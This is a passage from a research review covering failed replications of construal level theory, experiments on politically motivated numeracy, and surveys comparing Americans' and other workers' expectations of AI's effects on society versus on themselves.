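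Soderberg and colleagues had two reasons for not simply adopting the lower figure. First, real differences between studies can also make a funnel plot lopsided, and these studies differed a great deal. Second, unreliable measures make effects look smaller than they are, which could offset some of the publication bias. They also calculated that it would take 15,202 unpublished studies with an average effect of zero to make the overall result non-significant. But if researchers mainly publish results that favour a theory, the unpublished studies should average below zero, and far fewer of them would be enough.

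Maier and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the same data with a newer method. It fits statistical models with and without a real effect, and with and without publication bias, and gives more weight to those that fit the data better. According to Calderon and colleagues, the corrected direct effect was close to zero. Maier and colleagues also found far more positive results than studies of this size should produce. The typical study had 70 participants and would detect a true effect of 0.3, the trim-and-fill estimate, less than a quarter of the time.

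The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack reached a similar verdict in a 2022 blog post, *Construal Level Theory is Bullshit*. Schimmack estimated from the strength of the reported evidence that only about 14 percent of the statistical tests in Trope's articles should have been positive, but 74 percent were. The pattern was much the same in 200 articles on construal level by various researchers. Many of the tests had nothing to do with the theory's main claims, so the estimate is a rough guide at best. Schimmack also predicted that a large replication, then in preparation, would find an effect size below 0.2.

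Larger individual studies gave conflicting results. An unpublished 2009 experiment with 897 participants found that a distant date made choices slightly less abstract (−0.18). Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2020) repeated two experiments on likelihood, with 115 and 120 participants instead of the original 20 and 34, and found no effect in either.

The best result for the theory came from *Does temporal distance influence abstraction?* by Sánchez, Coleman and Ledgerwood, who preregistered their analysis and tested students at the University of California, Davis. Each student selected the date one day or one year away and spent a minute imagining life on that day before filling in the form. Among the 485 students who passed the attention checks, the average score was 12.60 out of 25 for the near date and 13.88 for the distant one (d = 0.276, interval 0.10 to 0.46). Ledgerwood had also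 worked on the 2015 meta-analysis, and Sánchez and colleagues concluded that its estimate was probably too high.

### The replication in 78 laboratories

In April 2026, Calderon and colleagues published the Construal Level International Multilab Replication, with 11,775 participants from 78 laboratories in 27 countries and regions. Their selection rules favoured the theory in some ways. They skipped studies that others had failed to replicate, and on Liberman's advice they left out perceptual measures, such as recognising an object from fragments of a picture. They also asked the original researchers for their materials. The published article on spatial distance described students imagining that they were helping a friend move, but the materials had them imagine their own move.

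The team repeated the 1998 experiment on time and the 2006 experiment on space as closely as possible. No earlier study of social distance or likelihood met all their criteria, so they designed new experiments on the same pattern. In the social experiment, a 24-year-old British woman might imagine the activities being done by either Hannah, who is 26 and shares her interests, or Paul, who is 44 and has little in common with her. In the likelihood experiment, participants imagined helping a friend who would move only if a job application succeeded. The friend put the chance of success at either 95 or 5 percent.

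The laboratories randomly assigned each participant to one of the four experiments and then to its near or distant version. In the table, a positive effect means that distance made choices more abstract, as the theory predicts.

| Kind of distance | Near version | Distant version | Average abstract choices (near, distant) | Effect (d) and 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Tomorrow | Next year | 9.09 and 9.41 out of 19 | 0.08 (0.003 to 0.16) |
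| Space | A new home just outside the participant's city | A new home near a distant city in the same country | 8.31 and 8.41 out of 13 | 0.04 (−0.03 to 0.11) |
| Social | A person like the participant | A person unlike the participant | 10.60 and 9.28 out of 25 | −0.27 (−0.34 to −0.19) |
| Likelihood | A 95 percent chance of the move | A 5 percent chance of the move | 4.53 and 4.62 out of 9 | 0.03 (−0.05 to 0.11) |

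Only time had an effect in the predicted direction that chance could not easily explain, and that effect was about a twelfth the size of the original. Moving the activities from tomorrow to next year raised the number of abstract choices, out of 19, by an average of about a third of a choice. A randomly chosen participant from the "next year" group would outscore one from the "tomorrow" group about 52 times in 100, compared with 74 times in 100 if the original effect were right. The small average also combined opposite changes, with choices becoming clearly more abstract for five of the 19 activities and clearly more concrete for another five.

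The samples were large enough to give each experiment a better than 99.9 percent chance of detecting a modest effect (d = 0.2). Results varied between laboratories by no more than chance would produce, and Calderon and colleagues found no evidence that country, language or taking part online made a difference.

In the replication, participants chose the abstract description 48 percent of the time for tomorrow and just under 50 percent for next year. A change this small would hardly matter in the example of the AI tutor, where the weight on high-level features rose by 0.5 and the tutor's value to the first parent rose by 6 points. These percentages are not the weights in the formula, but if the weight rose by a similar amount, the tutor's value to that parent would rise by only 0.2 points on a scale from −10 to 10.

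### Why social distance had the opposite effect

In the test of social distance, people described the actions of someone unlike themselves more concretely. This result appears to contradict the theory more than any of the others, but a flaw in the questionnaire probably caused it. A reviewer had warned before the study began that the abstract descriptions might be more pleasant. For "resisting temptation", for instance, the choice was between "saying 'no'" and "showing moral courage". When the team asked about 300 people to compare the two descriptions of each activity, they rated the abstract ones as more pleasant on average (d = 0.75).

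The danger was that participants would choose kinder descriptions for people like themselves. Calderon and colleagues looked for this in data from an older experiment on social distance, found no sign of it and went ahead with their study. In their own data, however, participants clearly picked the abstract description more often for the similar person, especially when it was much more pleasant than the concrete one.

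The team then estimated what participants would have chosen if both descriptions had been equally pleasant. The effect of social distance fell to almost zero (d = 0.006, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.07). The same correction raised the effect of time slightly, to 0.12, and left the effects of space and likelihood at 0.03. After the correction, there was no longer evidence that social distance makes people think more concretely, but there was also no evidence that it makes them think more abstractly. The correction depends on the statistical model, so a questionnaire with equally pleasant descriptions would be a better test.

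### The defenders' reply

Defenders of the theory responded in the same journal with *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*. They accept that the replication failed but attribute the failure to how the laboratories carried it out. They also argue that the effect should be expected because abstract ideas change less with distance. Soderberg and colleagues illustrate this with music. "Play a CD" is useless advice in a place or period without CDs, but "play some music" makes sense almost anywhere, so it helps to think about distant situations in general terms.

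One objection is that many participants were not paying attention. Calderon and colleagues asked them to recall the distance they had been told to imagine, which was the one detail that the experiment changed. Seventeen percent chose the wrong answer, and in the time experiment more than 21 percent did. Leaving these participants out made almost no difference. The effect of time stayed at 0.08, though its interval widened just enough to include zero. Some of those who remembered the date may still have ignored it while choosing between descriptions of brushing their teeth.

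The defenders also object that some translations changed the meaning of the materials and that some participants were not native speakers of the language they read. If bad translations hid an effect in some countries, laboratories that used the English text should have found larger effects than the rest, and there is no evidence that they did. This comparison is a weaker test of the objection about non-native speakers, because they could have taken part in any of the laboratories.

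The defenders' third group of objections is that the distances were confusing, weak or mixed up with pleasantness. They are right about pleasantness in the social experiment. To check the strength of the distances, Calderon and colleagues had asked participants to rate how near or distant one of the situations felt, and the distant versions felt much further away (d between 0.98 and 1.98). But each person rated a situation from an experiment they had not taken part in. The ratings show that "next year" sounds further away than "tomorrow", but they can't show that anyone felt that distance while filling in the form. The defenders therefore have a point when they say that these checks did not test the actual manipulations. However, laboratories whose participants saw a bigger difference in distance did not find bigger effects on abstraction, which counts against the objection that the distances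 were too weak.

Stronger methods may well produce a larger effect. Sánchez and colleagues made students work out the date and think about it for a minute, and their estimate was more than three times as large as the replication's. The intervals overlap between about 0.10 and 0.16, so a small true effect would fit both results. *A case study for optimizing research paradigms* also reports an effect of time, using a design in which the same people respond to both near and distant events. This design can detect smaller effects because stable differences between people cancel out. But participants see both dates, and the contrast may suggest that they should answer differently.

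The defenders report that a reanalysis of some of the replication's data and a new study of their own both show an effect of time. Calderon and colleagues found such an effect too, so this contradicts the replication less than it seems to. But an effect of 0.1 or 0.2 would mean that distance in time changes people's thinking only slightly, whereas according to the theory, distance is a basic influence on thought of every kind. Evidence for an effect of time also doesn't support the theory's claims about space, social distance or likelihood, for which the replication found no support at all.

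A second commentary, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Psychological Theories*, also raises concerns about design and measurement, but it mainly argues against treating the result as a simple success or failure. It recommends revising theories openly as evidence accumulates. Here, that would require a theory that predicts when distance changes how abstractly people think. Calderon and colleagues also call for such a theory, but nobody can yet specify those conditions reliably.

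### Choices and descriptions

The replication did not test whether distance changes choices or judgments, so the students in Tel Aviv who preferred interesting assignments for later, and the gamblers who preferred long shots in two months' time, may still have behaved as Trope and Liberman describe. Soderberg and colleagues analysed effects on choices and judgments separately and also found a medium-sized average, although publication bias may have affected those studies too.

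The replication does make it harder to explain such choices by abstraction. In the theory, the effect that passes through abstraction is the product of two others:

effect on judgment = (effect of distance on abstraction) × (effect of abstraction on judgment)

Suppose that thinking more abstractly by one standard deviation shifts a judgment by half a standard deviation. Moving an event from tomorrow to next year would then shift the judgment by 0.46 standard deviations under the original effect of 0.92, a substantial change, but by only 0.04 under the replication's 0.08, which is too little for an ordinary survey to detect. If people do choose very differently for next year, most of the difference must have another cause. They may forget that they will be just as busy then.

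Attempts to repeat the downstream experiments have also given little support to the original findings. McCarthy and colleagues (2018), in *An Investigation of Abstract Construal on Impression Formation*, repeated an experiment on how much a single word, "warm" or "cold", affects people's impression of a student. In the original experiment, the word mattered more if the student had attended the university ten years earlier (d = 0.41). With 1,069 participants at eight sites, the difference was 0.10, and its interval included zero. Other experiments tested whether distance makes moral judgments harsher, as in the example of the cheating student. One replication of these produced mixed results, and another found the opposite effect.

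The broadest check is *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), presented at a conference of the Society for the Improvement of Psychological Science. It repeated 20 randomly chosen published studies on the theory, with 6,513 participants in total. Nineteen failed to replicate, and the average effect was equivalent to a d of less than about 0.2. Random selection makes these failures hard to dismiss as the result of an unlucky choice of experiments.

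The replication also did not test whether people judge abstract and detailed descriptions of the same thing differently. Researchers can test this without assuming anything about distance, by changing only the description. The pleasantness ratings give the idea some support, since people rated abstract descriptions such as "showing moral courage" as more pleasant than plainer accounts of the same acts. But the difference ranged from almost nothing for some activities to very large for others, so it probably depends on what the descriptions mention, not just on how abstract they are.

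### What research on AI can still use

The distinction between gist and detail is still useful for describing and designing questions about AI. "The company automates customer service" and "the company ends forty contracts and lets a chatbot answer the phones" can describe the same decision. To test whether detail makes people more worried, a researcher should assign these descriptions at random and keep the date the same. Changing the date is a poor way to get people to imagine more detail, because it barely changes how abstractly they think. If an earlier date does make people more worried about AI, abstraction should be one of the last explanations to consider, unless the researcher has measured it.

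The replication did not test some comparisons that matter for AI. Its longest interval was a year, whereas questions about AI often concern decades. Soderberg and colleagues found larger effects when the two dates were further apart, but that analysis covered only gaps of a year or less, so it offers little guidance about 2045. The social experiment compared a similar stranger with a different one, rather than oneself with one's country. These experiments therefore neither directly support nor refute the idea that people see AI's effect on society abstractly and its effect on their own lives concretely.

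The flaw in the questionnaire suggests another possible reason for the self–society gap. Participants described people like themselves more flatteringly, and this tendency was larger than any effect of distance on abstraction in the project. People asked about AI might likewise picture someone like themselves using it sensibly and strangers misusing it. A survey could test this by describing two named people with the same job and the same AI tools, one who resembles the respondent and one who does not, and asking how well each will cope.

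## Experiments on whether group identity bends reasoning

According to the theory of identity-protective cognition, group loyalty should divide skilled reasoners more than unskilled ones. Kahan and colleagues tested this with a survey about climate change and then with an experiment in which people read a table of figures. Later experiments have mostly confirmed that people read figures more accurately when the right answer suits their side, but most have not confirmed that this bias is worse among skilled reasoners.

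### Science literacy and climate risk

In a survey published in 2012, Kahan and colleagues asked 1,540 American adults how serious a risk climate change was. They also tested respondents' scientific knowledge and their numeracy, which is the ability and inclination to reason with numbers. People with higher scores were on average slightly less worried about climate change, the opposite of what we would expect if people were unconcerned because they didn't understand the science.

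That average combined two opposite trends. As scores rose, concern fell among people who valued hierarchy and self-reliance but rose a little among people who valued equality and community. The two groups therefore differed most among the highest scorers, who were best equipped to understand the science.

A survey like this can't show why. People with high scores may use their skill to defend their group's position, as Kahan believes. They may also read more, and people with different values read different things.

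### One table with two labels

To find out whether people use their skills selectively, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, showed 1,111 American adults the results of an invented study. Some participants read about a new cream for skin rashes, and others read about cities that had banned people from carrying concealed handguns. One version of the skin-cream table looked like this:

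| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

Participants had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better, or more likely to get worse, than people who didn't. "Better" is tempting because 223 is much larger than 75, and also larger than 107. But more than twice as many people used the cream as went without it, so the right method is to compare proportions:

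used the cream: 223 / (223 + 75) = 75 percent got better

did not use it: 107 / (107 + 21) = 84 percent got better

The people who used the cream did worse. In a second version, the researchers swapped the column headings, which made "better" the right answer and "worse" the tempting one. The two gun-control versions used the same four numbers as counts of cities where crime had fallen or risen the following year.

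Across all the versions, 59 percent of participants got the answer wrong, which is worse than guessing. In the skin-cream versions, more numerate participants did much better, and politics made no meaningful difference. Three-quarters of those in the top tenth for numeracy got the right answer, compared with only 57 percent in the gun-control versions.

Kahan and colleagues then used a statistical model to compare liberal Democrats with conservative Republicans at two levels of numeracy. Among people who answered seven of the nine numeracy questions correctly, those whose side would welcome the right answer were 45 percentage points more likely to find it than those whose side would not. Among those who answered three correctly, the gap was 25 points.

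The researchers suggest that people stop thinking once they reach an answer they like. When the tempting but wrong answer is unwelcome, people look again, but only numerate people then find the mistake. The detailed results fit this explanation. When the figures showed that the ban reduced crime, highly numerate liberals were 32 points more likely to be right than less numerate liberals. When the figures showed that it increased crime, the advantage was only 11 points, which could easily be due to chance. Highly numerate conservatives had a 21-point advantage over less numerate conservatives when the right answer was welcome and a 3-point advantage when it was not.

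The most important figure is the 20-point difference between the gaps of 45 and 25 points. The experiment measured it imprecisely, with a margin of error of 16 points, so the true difference could be anywhere from 4 to 36 points.

To the researchers' surprise, a participant with average politics and average numeracy was 26 percentage points more likely to read the gun-control table correctly when it showed that the ban had increased crime than when it showed a decrease. Kahan and colleagues suggest that many participants of all political views expected the ban to fail. If so, people's expectations affected how carefully they read the table even when they had no party position to defend.

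### What happened when others repeated it

The experiment supports two claims, and the evidence for them has diverged. The first is partisan bias, meaning that people read the figures more accurately when the right answer suits their side. The second is motivated numeracy, meaning that this bias is larger among people who are good with numbers.

In *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, an early attempt to repeat the experiment, Ballarini and Sloman reported partisan bias but no motivated numeracy. Kahan objected that their sample was too small and included too few conservatives to test his result, which started an argument about what counts as a replication. Emails from the dispute appear in *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), a post on a statistics blog, where a commenter puts the sample at 55 people. Kahan was right that a study this small could not overturn his own, even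 though each participant completed several tasks.

That defence doesn't work against the larger studies that followed. In *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), Persson and colleagues tested about 3,000 people and found no general tendency for numeracy to increase political bias.

The best test so far is *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023). Kahan had argued that replications failed because their samples did not represent ordinary Americans, so Stagnaro and colleagues used a randomly recruited national panel of 2,355 people. One of the original researchers agreed beforehand that the panel was representative enough. Each participant saw Kahan's numbers in a table about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxation.

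Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the right answer suited their politics, with an interval from about 5 to 13.5 points. But numeracy improved their accuracy by almost exactly the same amount whether the answer suited them or not. For the table on gun control, the original topic, the bias was actually larger among people with below-average numeracy (19 points) than among the rest (2 points), though fewer than 500 people saw that table and the difference between the groups could be chance.

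Stagnaro and colleagues list ten earlier teams that tried to reproduce motivated numeracy. One, in Australia, succeeded, six failed, and three, including Persson's, had mixed results. There is therefore little experimental support for predicting that the most capable reasoners will be the most divided over AI if it becomes a partisan issue. Highly educated partisans may still come to disagree sharply, as they have on climate change, but not necessarily because of how they process each new piece of evidence.

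Partisan bias is better established, but it doesn't appear everywhere. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* describes an experiment in which 1,114 Americans read similar tables about masks, vaccines, lockdowns and the drug hydroxychloroquine. Although these topics were bitterly partisan, Democrats and Republicans were about equally accurate on all of them.

The bias also depends on how hard the figures are to read. Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, gave British participants a table about whether allowing Muslim prayer rooms in German towns affected support for Islamic extremism. Participants did better when the right answer matched their ideology. They then saw the same problem again, either with instructions on how to do the calculation, which reduced the bias only slightly, or with percentages added to the table, which reduced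 it substantially. Seeing the problem twice can't explain much of the larger improvement, because the participants who received instructions also saw it twice. It seems that people were failing to work out the unwelcome result more than refusing to accept it.

Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, suggest that motivated numeracy is driven by people's prior beliefs rather than party loyalty. Among 1,000 adults recruited online, greater numeracy did not increase bias in favour of a person's party, but it did increase bias in favour of what the person already believed. This was as true of skin cream as of gun control. Group loyalty would not easily explain the skin cream result, because people's opinions of an unnamed skin cream are unlikely to matter to their friends.

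In their data, however, participants solved the skin-cream problem correctly 37 percent of the time when the answer matched their expectations and 61 percent when it contradicted them, the reverse of ordinary bias. The analysis of prior attitudes was not part of the original plan. The result is a reason to measure beliefs in future studies, but it is not strong evidence about how beliefs work.

### Why a partisan difference does not prove a protective motive

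The psychologists Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand have raised the main objection to Kahan's interpretation. Democrats and Republicans begin an experiment with different beliefs, partly for reasons unrelated to loyalty, such as their experiences and the sources they trust. They also can't be sure that new evidence is reliable, and it is reasonable to doubt evidence that contradicts a well-founded belief. Someone whose bathroom scales show a loss of 20 kilograms overnight should doubt the scales. Two people who are trying only to be accurate can therefore judge the same study differently.

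A small calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that Anna thinks there is a 90 percent chance that a handgun ban reduces crime, and Ben thinks there is a 10 percent chance. Both read a study reporting that it does. Before seeing the result, both think the study has an 80 percent chance of being sound, in which case it gives the true answer. Otherwise it is flawed, and its result is no better than a coin toss. By Bayes' rule, the probability that each of them should now give to the study being sound is:

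Anna: (0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.88

Ben: (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.44

Anna thinks the study is very probably sound, and Ben thinks it is more likely flawed than sound. If an experimenter asked them only to rate the study, their answers would look like partisan bias, even though neither of them is protecting a belief or a group identity.

Anna and Ben have also learned the same amount from the study. Bayes' rule can be written as

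odds after the evidence = odds before it × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. For both of them, the reported result has a probability of 0.9 if the ban works and 0.1 if it doesn't, so the ratio is 9. Ben moves from 10 percent to 50 percent, and Anna from 90 percent to about 99 percent.

In a passage quoted in *Reasoning about climate change* (Bago, Rand and Pennycook, 2023), Kahan defines politically motivated reasoning as adjusting the likelihood ratio, or the weight given to evidence, to fit the position of one's group. He distinguishes this from confirmation bias, in which the weight depends on what a person already believes. By this definition, a study has to separate group membership from prior belief before it can show identity protection.

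The objection needs one more step to cover the table experiment, which asked only what the figures showed, because beliefs about guns don't change the result of dividing 223 by 298. But checking a calculation takes effort, and people have good reason to check a surprising result more carefully than an expected one. An accountant who finds an unexplained profit will go through the books again. Participants who expected a ban to fail would recheck a table that seemed to show it working, and the numerate ones would find the mistake in their first reading. Expectations alone could produce everything that Kahan and colleagues observed.

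Bago and colleagues tested whether careful thought makes people follow their party more closely. They asked Americans how much they agreed with arguments for and against human-caused climate change. Some participants could take as long as they liked. Others had 28 seconds for each argument and had to remember a pattern of dots at the same time, which left them little capacity to think. More thought made participants' answers fit better with what they already believed about the climate. Once the researchers had taken those beliefs into account, more thought did not increase the influence of party, though it should have if people use reasoning to defend their party.

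People's beliefs may differ because they get their news from different sources. In *Beliefs About COVID-19 in Canada, the United Kingdom, and the United States*, trust in the news media predicted false beliefs about the virus more consistently than party or ideology did. One would expect this if people mostly reasoned sensibly from different information, although group loyalty may influence which media they trust.

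### Replies to the objection

Kahan's defenders can answer that a person's existing beliefs may result from years of protecting an identity. If a conservative doubts climate science because doubting it has always pleased their friends, adjusting for that doubt removes the effect the researcher is looking for. Bago and colleagues accept that identity can shape beliefs in this way. They claim only that a difference that disappears after the adjustment fits both explanations, so it can't count as evidence for either.

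Stagnaro and colleagues asked participants for their position on the topic before showing them the table. After adjusting for that position, they found that participants were still 8.1 points more accurate when the right answer suited their politics, down from 9.3 points before the adjustment. This is good evidence that party matters beyond the belief they measured. But one question about a policy is a crude measure of what a person knows about it, so unmeasured beliefs could account for some of the remaining difference.

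The strongest reply uses new identities instead of existing parties. In two experiments with 1,411 American adults, reported in *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation*, Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski (2026) assigned people to identities at random. Participants still needed less convincing to accept information that favoured their new identity than information that went against it. Differences in prior knowledge can't explain this bias, because random assignment meant that the groups did not differ in what they knew beforehand.

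These experiments show that group membership can bias judgment by itself. They don't show how much of the disagreement between real Democrats and Republicans arises this way. They also don't test Kahan's proposed motive, which is to keep one's friends in the group, because someone who joined a group a few minutes ago has no friends in it yet. The bias may instead arise just because people like good news about anything connected with themselves.

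Paying people for correct answers gives them a reason to put accuracy before loyalty, but it does not settle whether group identity bends their reasoning. In some earlier studies, payment considerably reduced partisan differences, which suggests that some participants had been cheering for their side rather than reporting what they believed. Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt (2024), in *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives*, used political statements that their 1,344 participants had not seen before, and found that partisan belief in them persisted despite payment. Those participants were probably sincere, but sincere answers may come from an unconscious wish to fit in or from an honest difference in background beliefs, and payment would not necessarily change either.

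Together, the experiments make it likely that group identity biases reasoning somewhat. The effect in the best large study is about 8 or 9 points, far smaller than the 45 points in the famous original experiment. Nobody has yet shown that fear of social punishment causes the effect.

### What a test about AI would need

No published experiment on identity protection in beliefs about AI's risks appears to have combined a randomly assigned group cue, a measure of prior beliefs and a reward for accuracy. Three studies have some of these features.

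*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) describes an experiment in which Americans read about deceptive uses of AI by either Democratic or Republican candidates. The researchers wanted to know whether partisans would judge such behaviour less harshly when their own side did it. They also asked participants about regulating AI and halting its development. Whether to halt development is partly a question of values, so the researchers had no correct answer to reward.

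DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. A short message saying that the chatbot was biased against the participant's party reduced the chatbot's persuasive effect by 28 percent. The message was randomly assigned, but it concerned the chatbot's honesty rather than the dangers of AI. It is also sensible to trust a source less after hearing that it is biased.

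The closest design is a registered experiment called *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, scheduled for August to November 2026. Participants first report what they expect AI to do. The researchers then randomly assign them to think about a particular identity, such as their economic one, and ask them to divide $100 among four organisations that deal with different effects of AI. However, how participants divide the money depends on what they care about as well as on what they believe.

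A better test could adapt Kahan's table to show whether hospitals that adopted an AI system for reading scans later made more or fewer errors. A week before seeing the table, participants would say what they expect such systems to do and how sure they are. Just before seeing it, some would read quotations from leading Democrats saying these systems cause errors and from leading Republicans saying they prevent them. Others would read the reverse, and a third group would read nothing about parties. The quotations should be genuine, which is possible if politicians in both parties have made both kinds of statement.

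Asking participants what a table shows has an advantage over asking them about policy, because even a trusted party's opinion is no guide to what the figures show. The party's claim could still change what participants expect to find, and so how carefully they check. To control for this, another group should read the same claim from a medical body that they trust as much as their party. If the party's claim biases participants' reading of the table more than the medical body's does, expectations are not the whole explanation.

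The researchers should also pay a random half of the participants for correct answers, to find out how many of the others give answers they don't believe in order to support their side. They should tell a random half that fellow supporters of their party will see their answers. If Kahan is right about the motive, this should increase the bias. None of the experiments on tables described here varied whether participants expected their group to see their answers.

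The same method could test whether identity helps produce the self–society gap. Some participants could estimate AI's effect on jobs nationwide, and others its effect on their own job. If group loyalty contributes to the gap, a party cue should change the national estimates more than the personal ones.

Such an experiment would have to be very large. About 1,000 people are enough for an 80 percent chance of detecting a bias of 9 points. Detecting that payment halves the bias would take about 15,000, because researchers would be looking for a 4.5-point difference between two rough estimates. Kahan's experiment had the same problem. It compared the bias at two levels of numeracy, and only about half of its 1,111 participants read about guns.

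Researchers may not have long to run this experiment, because participants will believe either version of the cue only while the parties' positions on AI remain unfamiliar. The Washington Times (2026) reports that views of AI companies were about the same in both parties in 2024 but have since diverged. Other issues have divided the parties within months. *Political identity and risk politics* (Raile, Haines and colleagues, 2024) reports surveys from April and September 2020, mainly of people in a single state. Democrats saw the coronavirus as the main threat throughout, while Republicans soon came to worry more about their freedoms and the economy.

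## Surveys that ask about society and about oneself

In February 2026, Gottfried and colleagues asked 5,119 American adults what kind of impact AI would have over the next 20 years, first on society and then on "you, personally". Forty percent expected a negative impact on society, while 31 percent expected one on themselves. Only 16 percent expected a positive impact on society, compared with 23 percent for themselves. The answers can be compared more directly than in most surveys because both questions had the same time horizon and answer choices. The nine-point gap in negative answers is far smaller than the 40-point gap in Quinnipiac University's March poll.

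In the full results from Pew Research Center (2026), nearly all of the nine-point gap comes from the most pessimistic answer. Twenty percent of respondents expected a "very negative" impact on society, but only 12 percent expected one on themselves. The shares expecting a "somewhat negative" impact were almost the same, at 20 percent for society and 19 percent for themselves. Respondents always answered the question about society first, so some may have taken the second question as asking how their own case differed.

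*How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that young adults were the most pessimistic on both questions. Among people under 30, 48 percent expected a negative impact on society and 37 percent on themselves. Among people aged 65 and over, the figures were 35 and 28 percent. The gap between the two answers was narrowest in this oldest group, at seven points. If people were mainly thinking about jobs, it should have been widest there, because most people that age have retired.

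Questions about AI's effects so far can produce a wider gap. YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026) surveyed 2,177 US citizens from an opt-in panel. 44 percent said AI's effects on society had been negative, and 26 percent said this of its effects on their own lives. The shares who called the effects positive were almost identical, at 29 percent for society and 30 percent for their own lives.

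McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, reported that 71 percent of American adults in June 2026 expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64 percent in 2024. Only 5 percent expected more jobs. The question did not ask how many fewer, so someone who expected a 1 percent decline gave the same answer as someone who expected half of all jobs to disappear.

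### Workers on the job market and on their own jobs

Surveys of workers tend to show wider gaps, but the questions they pair are less closely matched. The Philadelphia Fed (2026), one of the US central bank's regional banks, surveyed 2,632 employed adults between December 2025 and January 2026. Sixty-three percent agreed that AI is affecting the job market overall, and 13 percent disagreed. When asked whether AI is affecting their own job and career opportunities, 27 percent agreed and 47 percent disagreed.

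These answers are consistent. If AI is affecting the jobs of 27 percent of workers, then it is affecting the job market, and the 63 percent who said so were right. "Affecting" also covers good effects, so an accountant who won a promotion by learning to use AI tools should agree with both statements.

The Boston Fed's *Workers' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compared workers' worries about their own jobs with their expectations for their industry, which they probably know better than the whole economy. In December 2025, 10 percent of workers were worried about losing their job to AI, while 60 percent expected AI to cause layoffs or reduce the number of workers in their industry. In trade, manufacturing and transportation, the figures were 3 and 65 percent. But a few dozen dismissals at one company count as layoffs in the industry, so nearly everyone in it can expect layoffs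 and still have little reason to worry about their own job.

In September 2025, the polling company YouGov surveyed about 4,900 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, India and Brazil for Udemy, a company that sells online training. According to Udemy's *Inside the AI Blind Spot* (2025), 70 percent of British workers worried about AI's effect on jobs across the economy, and 39 percent worried about their own job security. Digital Watch's *Most workers see AI risk but not for themselves* gives the American figures as 72 and 47 percent. Udemy suggests that optimism bias causes the gap and recommends more training, but it acknowledges in *Workers Think They're Ready for AI* that it can't say for sure why the two figures differ.

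Later accounts can make such results seem more definite than they are. A World Economic Forum article (2026) described the 39 percent as workers who "believe their own jobs are at risk", but the survey had measured worry, not how likely people thought they were to lose their jobs.

Poland Insight's *AI Won't Replace Me* describes a survey in which a representative sample of Poles rated AI's risks lowest for "you and your close ones", higher for someone in their city, higher again for a citizen, and highest for a person in the world. The psychologist Paweł Muniak of SWPS University interprets this as evidence of unrealistic optimism. Women saw more risk than men overall, but the pattern was the same for both.

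The table sets the questions side by side. Quotation marks show the wording of a questionnaire, and the other entries summarise the question.

| Survey | Question about society or others | Question about oneself | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues, US adults | "impact of artificial intelligence (AI) on society over the next 20 years" | "impact of artificial intelligence (AI) on you, personally over the next 20 years" | Negative: 40 percent for society, 31 percent for self |
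| YouGov, US citizens | "effects of the following technologies on society" | "effects of the following technologies on your own life" | AI negative so far: 44 percent for society, 26 percent for self |
| Quinnipiac University, US adults and workers | "a decrease in the number of job opportunities for people" | "How concerned are you that artificial intelligence may make your job obsolete" | 70 percent expected a decrease, 30 percent of workers were concerned |
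| Philadelphia Fed, US workers | Agreeing that AI "is affecting the job market overall" | Agreeing that AI "is affecting my personal job and career opportunities" | Agreed: 63 percent for the market, 27 percent for own job |
| Boston Fed, US workers | Expecting layoffs or fewer workers in one's industry because of AI | "I am worried that I will lose my job due to AI" | 60 percent expected this for their industry, 10 percent were worried for themselves |
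| Udemy, UK workers | Worry about AI's effect on jobs across the economy | Worry about one's own job security | 70 percent for the economy, 39 percent for self |
| Poland Insight, Polish adults | Risk to someone in one's city, a citizen, or a person in the world | Risk to oneself and one's close ones | Lowest for self and close ones, highest for a person in the world |

The personal figure depends heavily on the wording and on who answers. In YouGov's May survey of Americans (2026), 51 percent were very or somewhat worried about AI's effect on the jobs that they and their families depend on. Axios' *Most lower-wage workers think AI threatens their jobs* (2026) reported that 49 percent of the workers in its poll thought they "could" lose their jobs to AI. Both figures are about five times the Boston Fed's 10 percent, which counted only people who chose 4 or 5 on a 1-to-5 scale of worry.

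Wording can even reverse the gap. When Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed Americans in 2024, 17 percent expected AI to have a positive impact on the United States over 20 years. According to KIRO 7, a Seattle television station, about twice as many expected a negative impact, and an even larger share, 43 percent, thought AI would harm them personally. The personal question asked about benefit and harm rather than a positive or negative impact. If only one question offered a middle answer, that alone could have caused the reversal.

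### When the gap is a mistake

Suppose that 100 workers agree that AI will cost exactly 30 of them their jobs within ten years. Let p₁ be the first worker's chance of losing their job, p₂ the second worker's, and so on. The chances must add up to the number of jobs lost:

p₁ + p₂ + … + p₁₀₀ = 30

The average chance is therefore 30 percent, however unevenly the risk is spread, and even if the losses come all at once because a whole department closes.

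Any one worker may still be right to say 5 percent, and so may 60 of them if the other 40 have an average chance of 67.5 percent. But if all 100 say 5 percent, their answers add up to only five lost jobs, which contradicts the forecast of 30.

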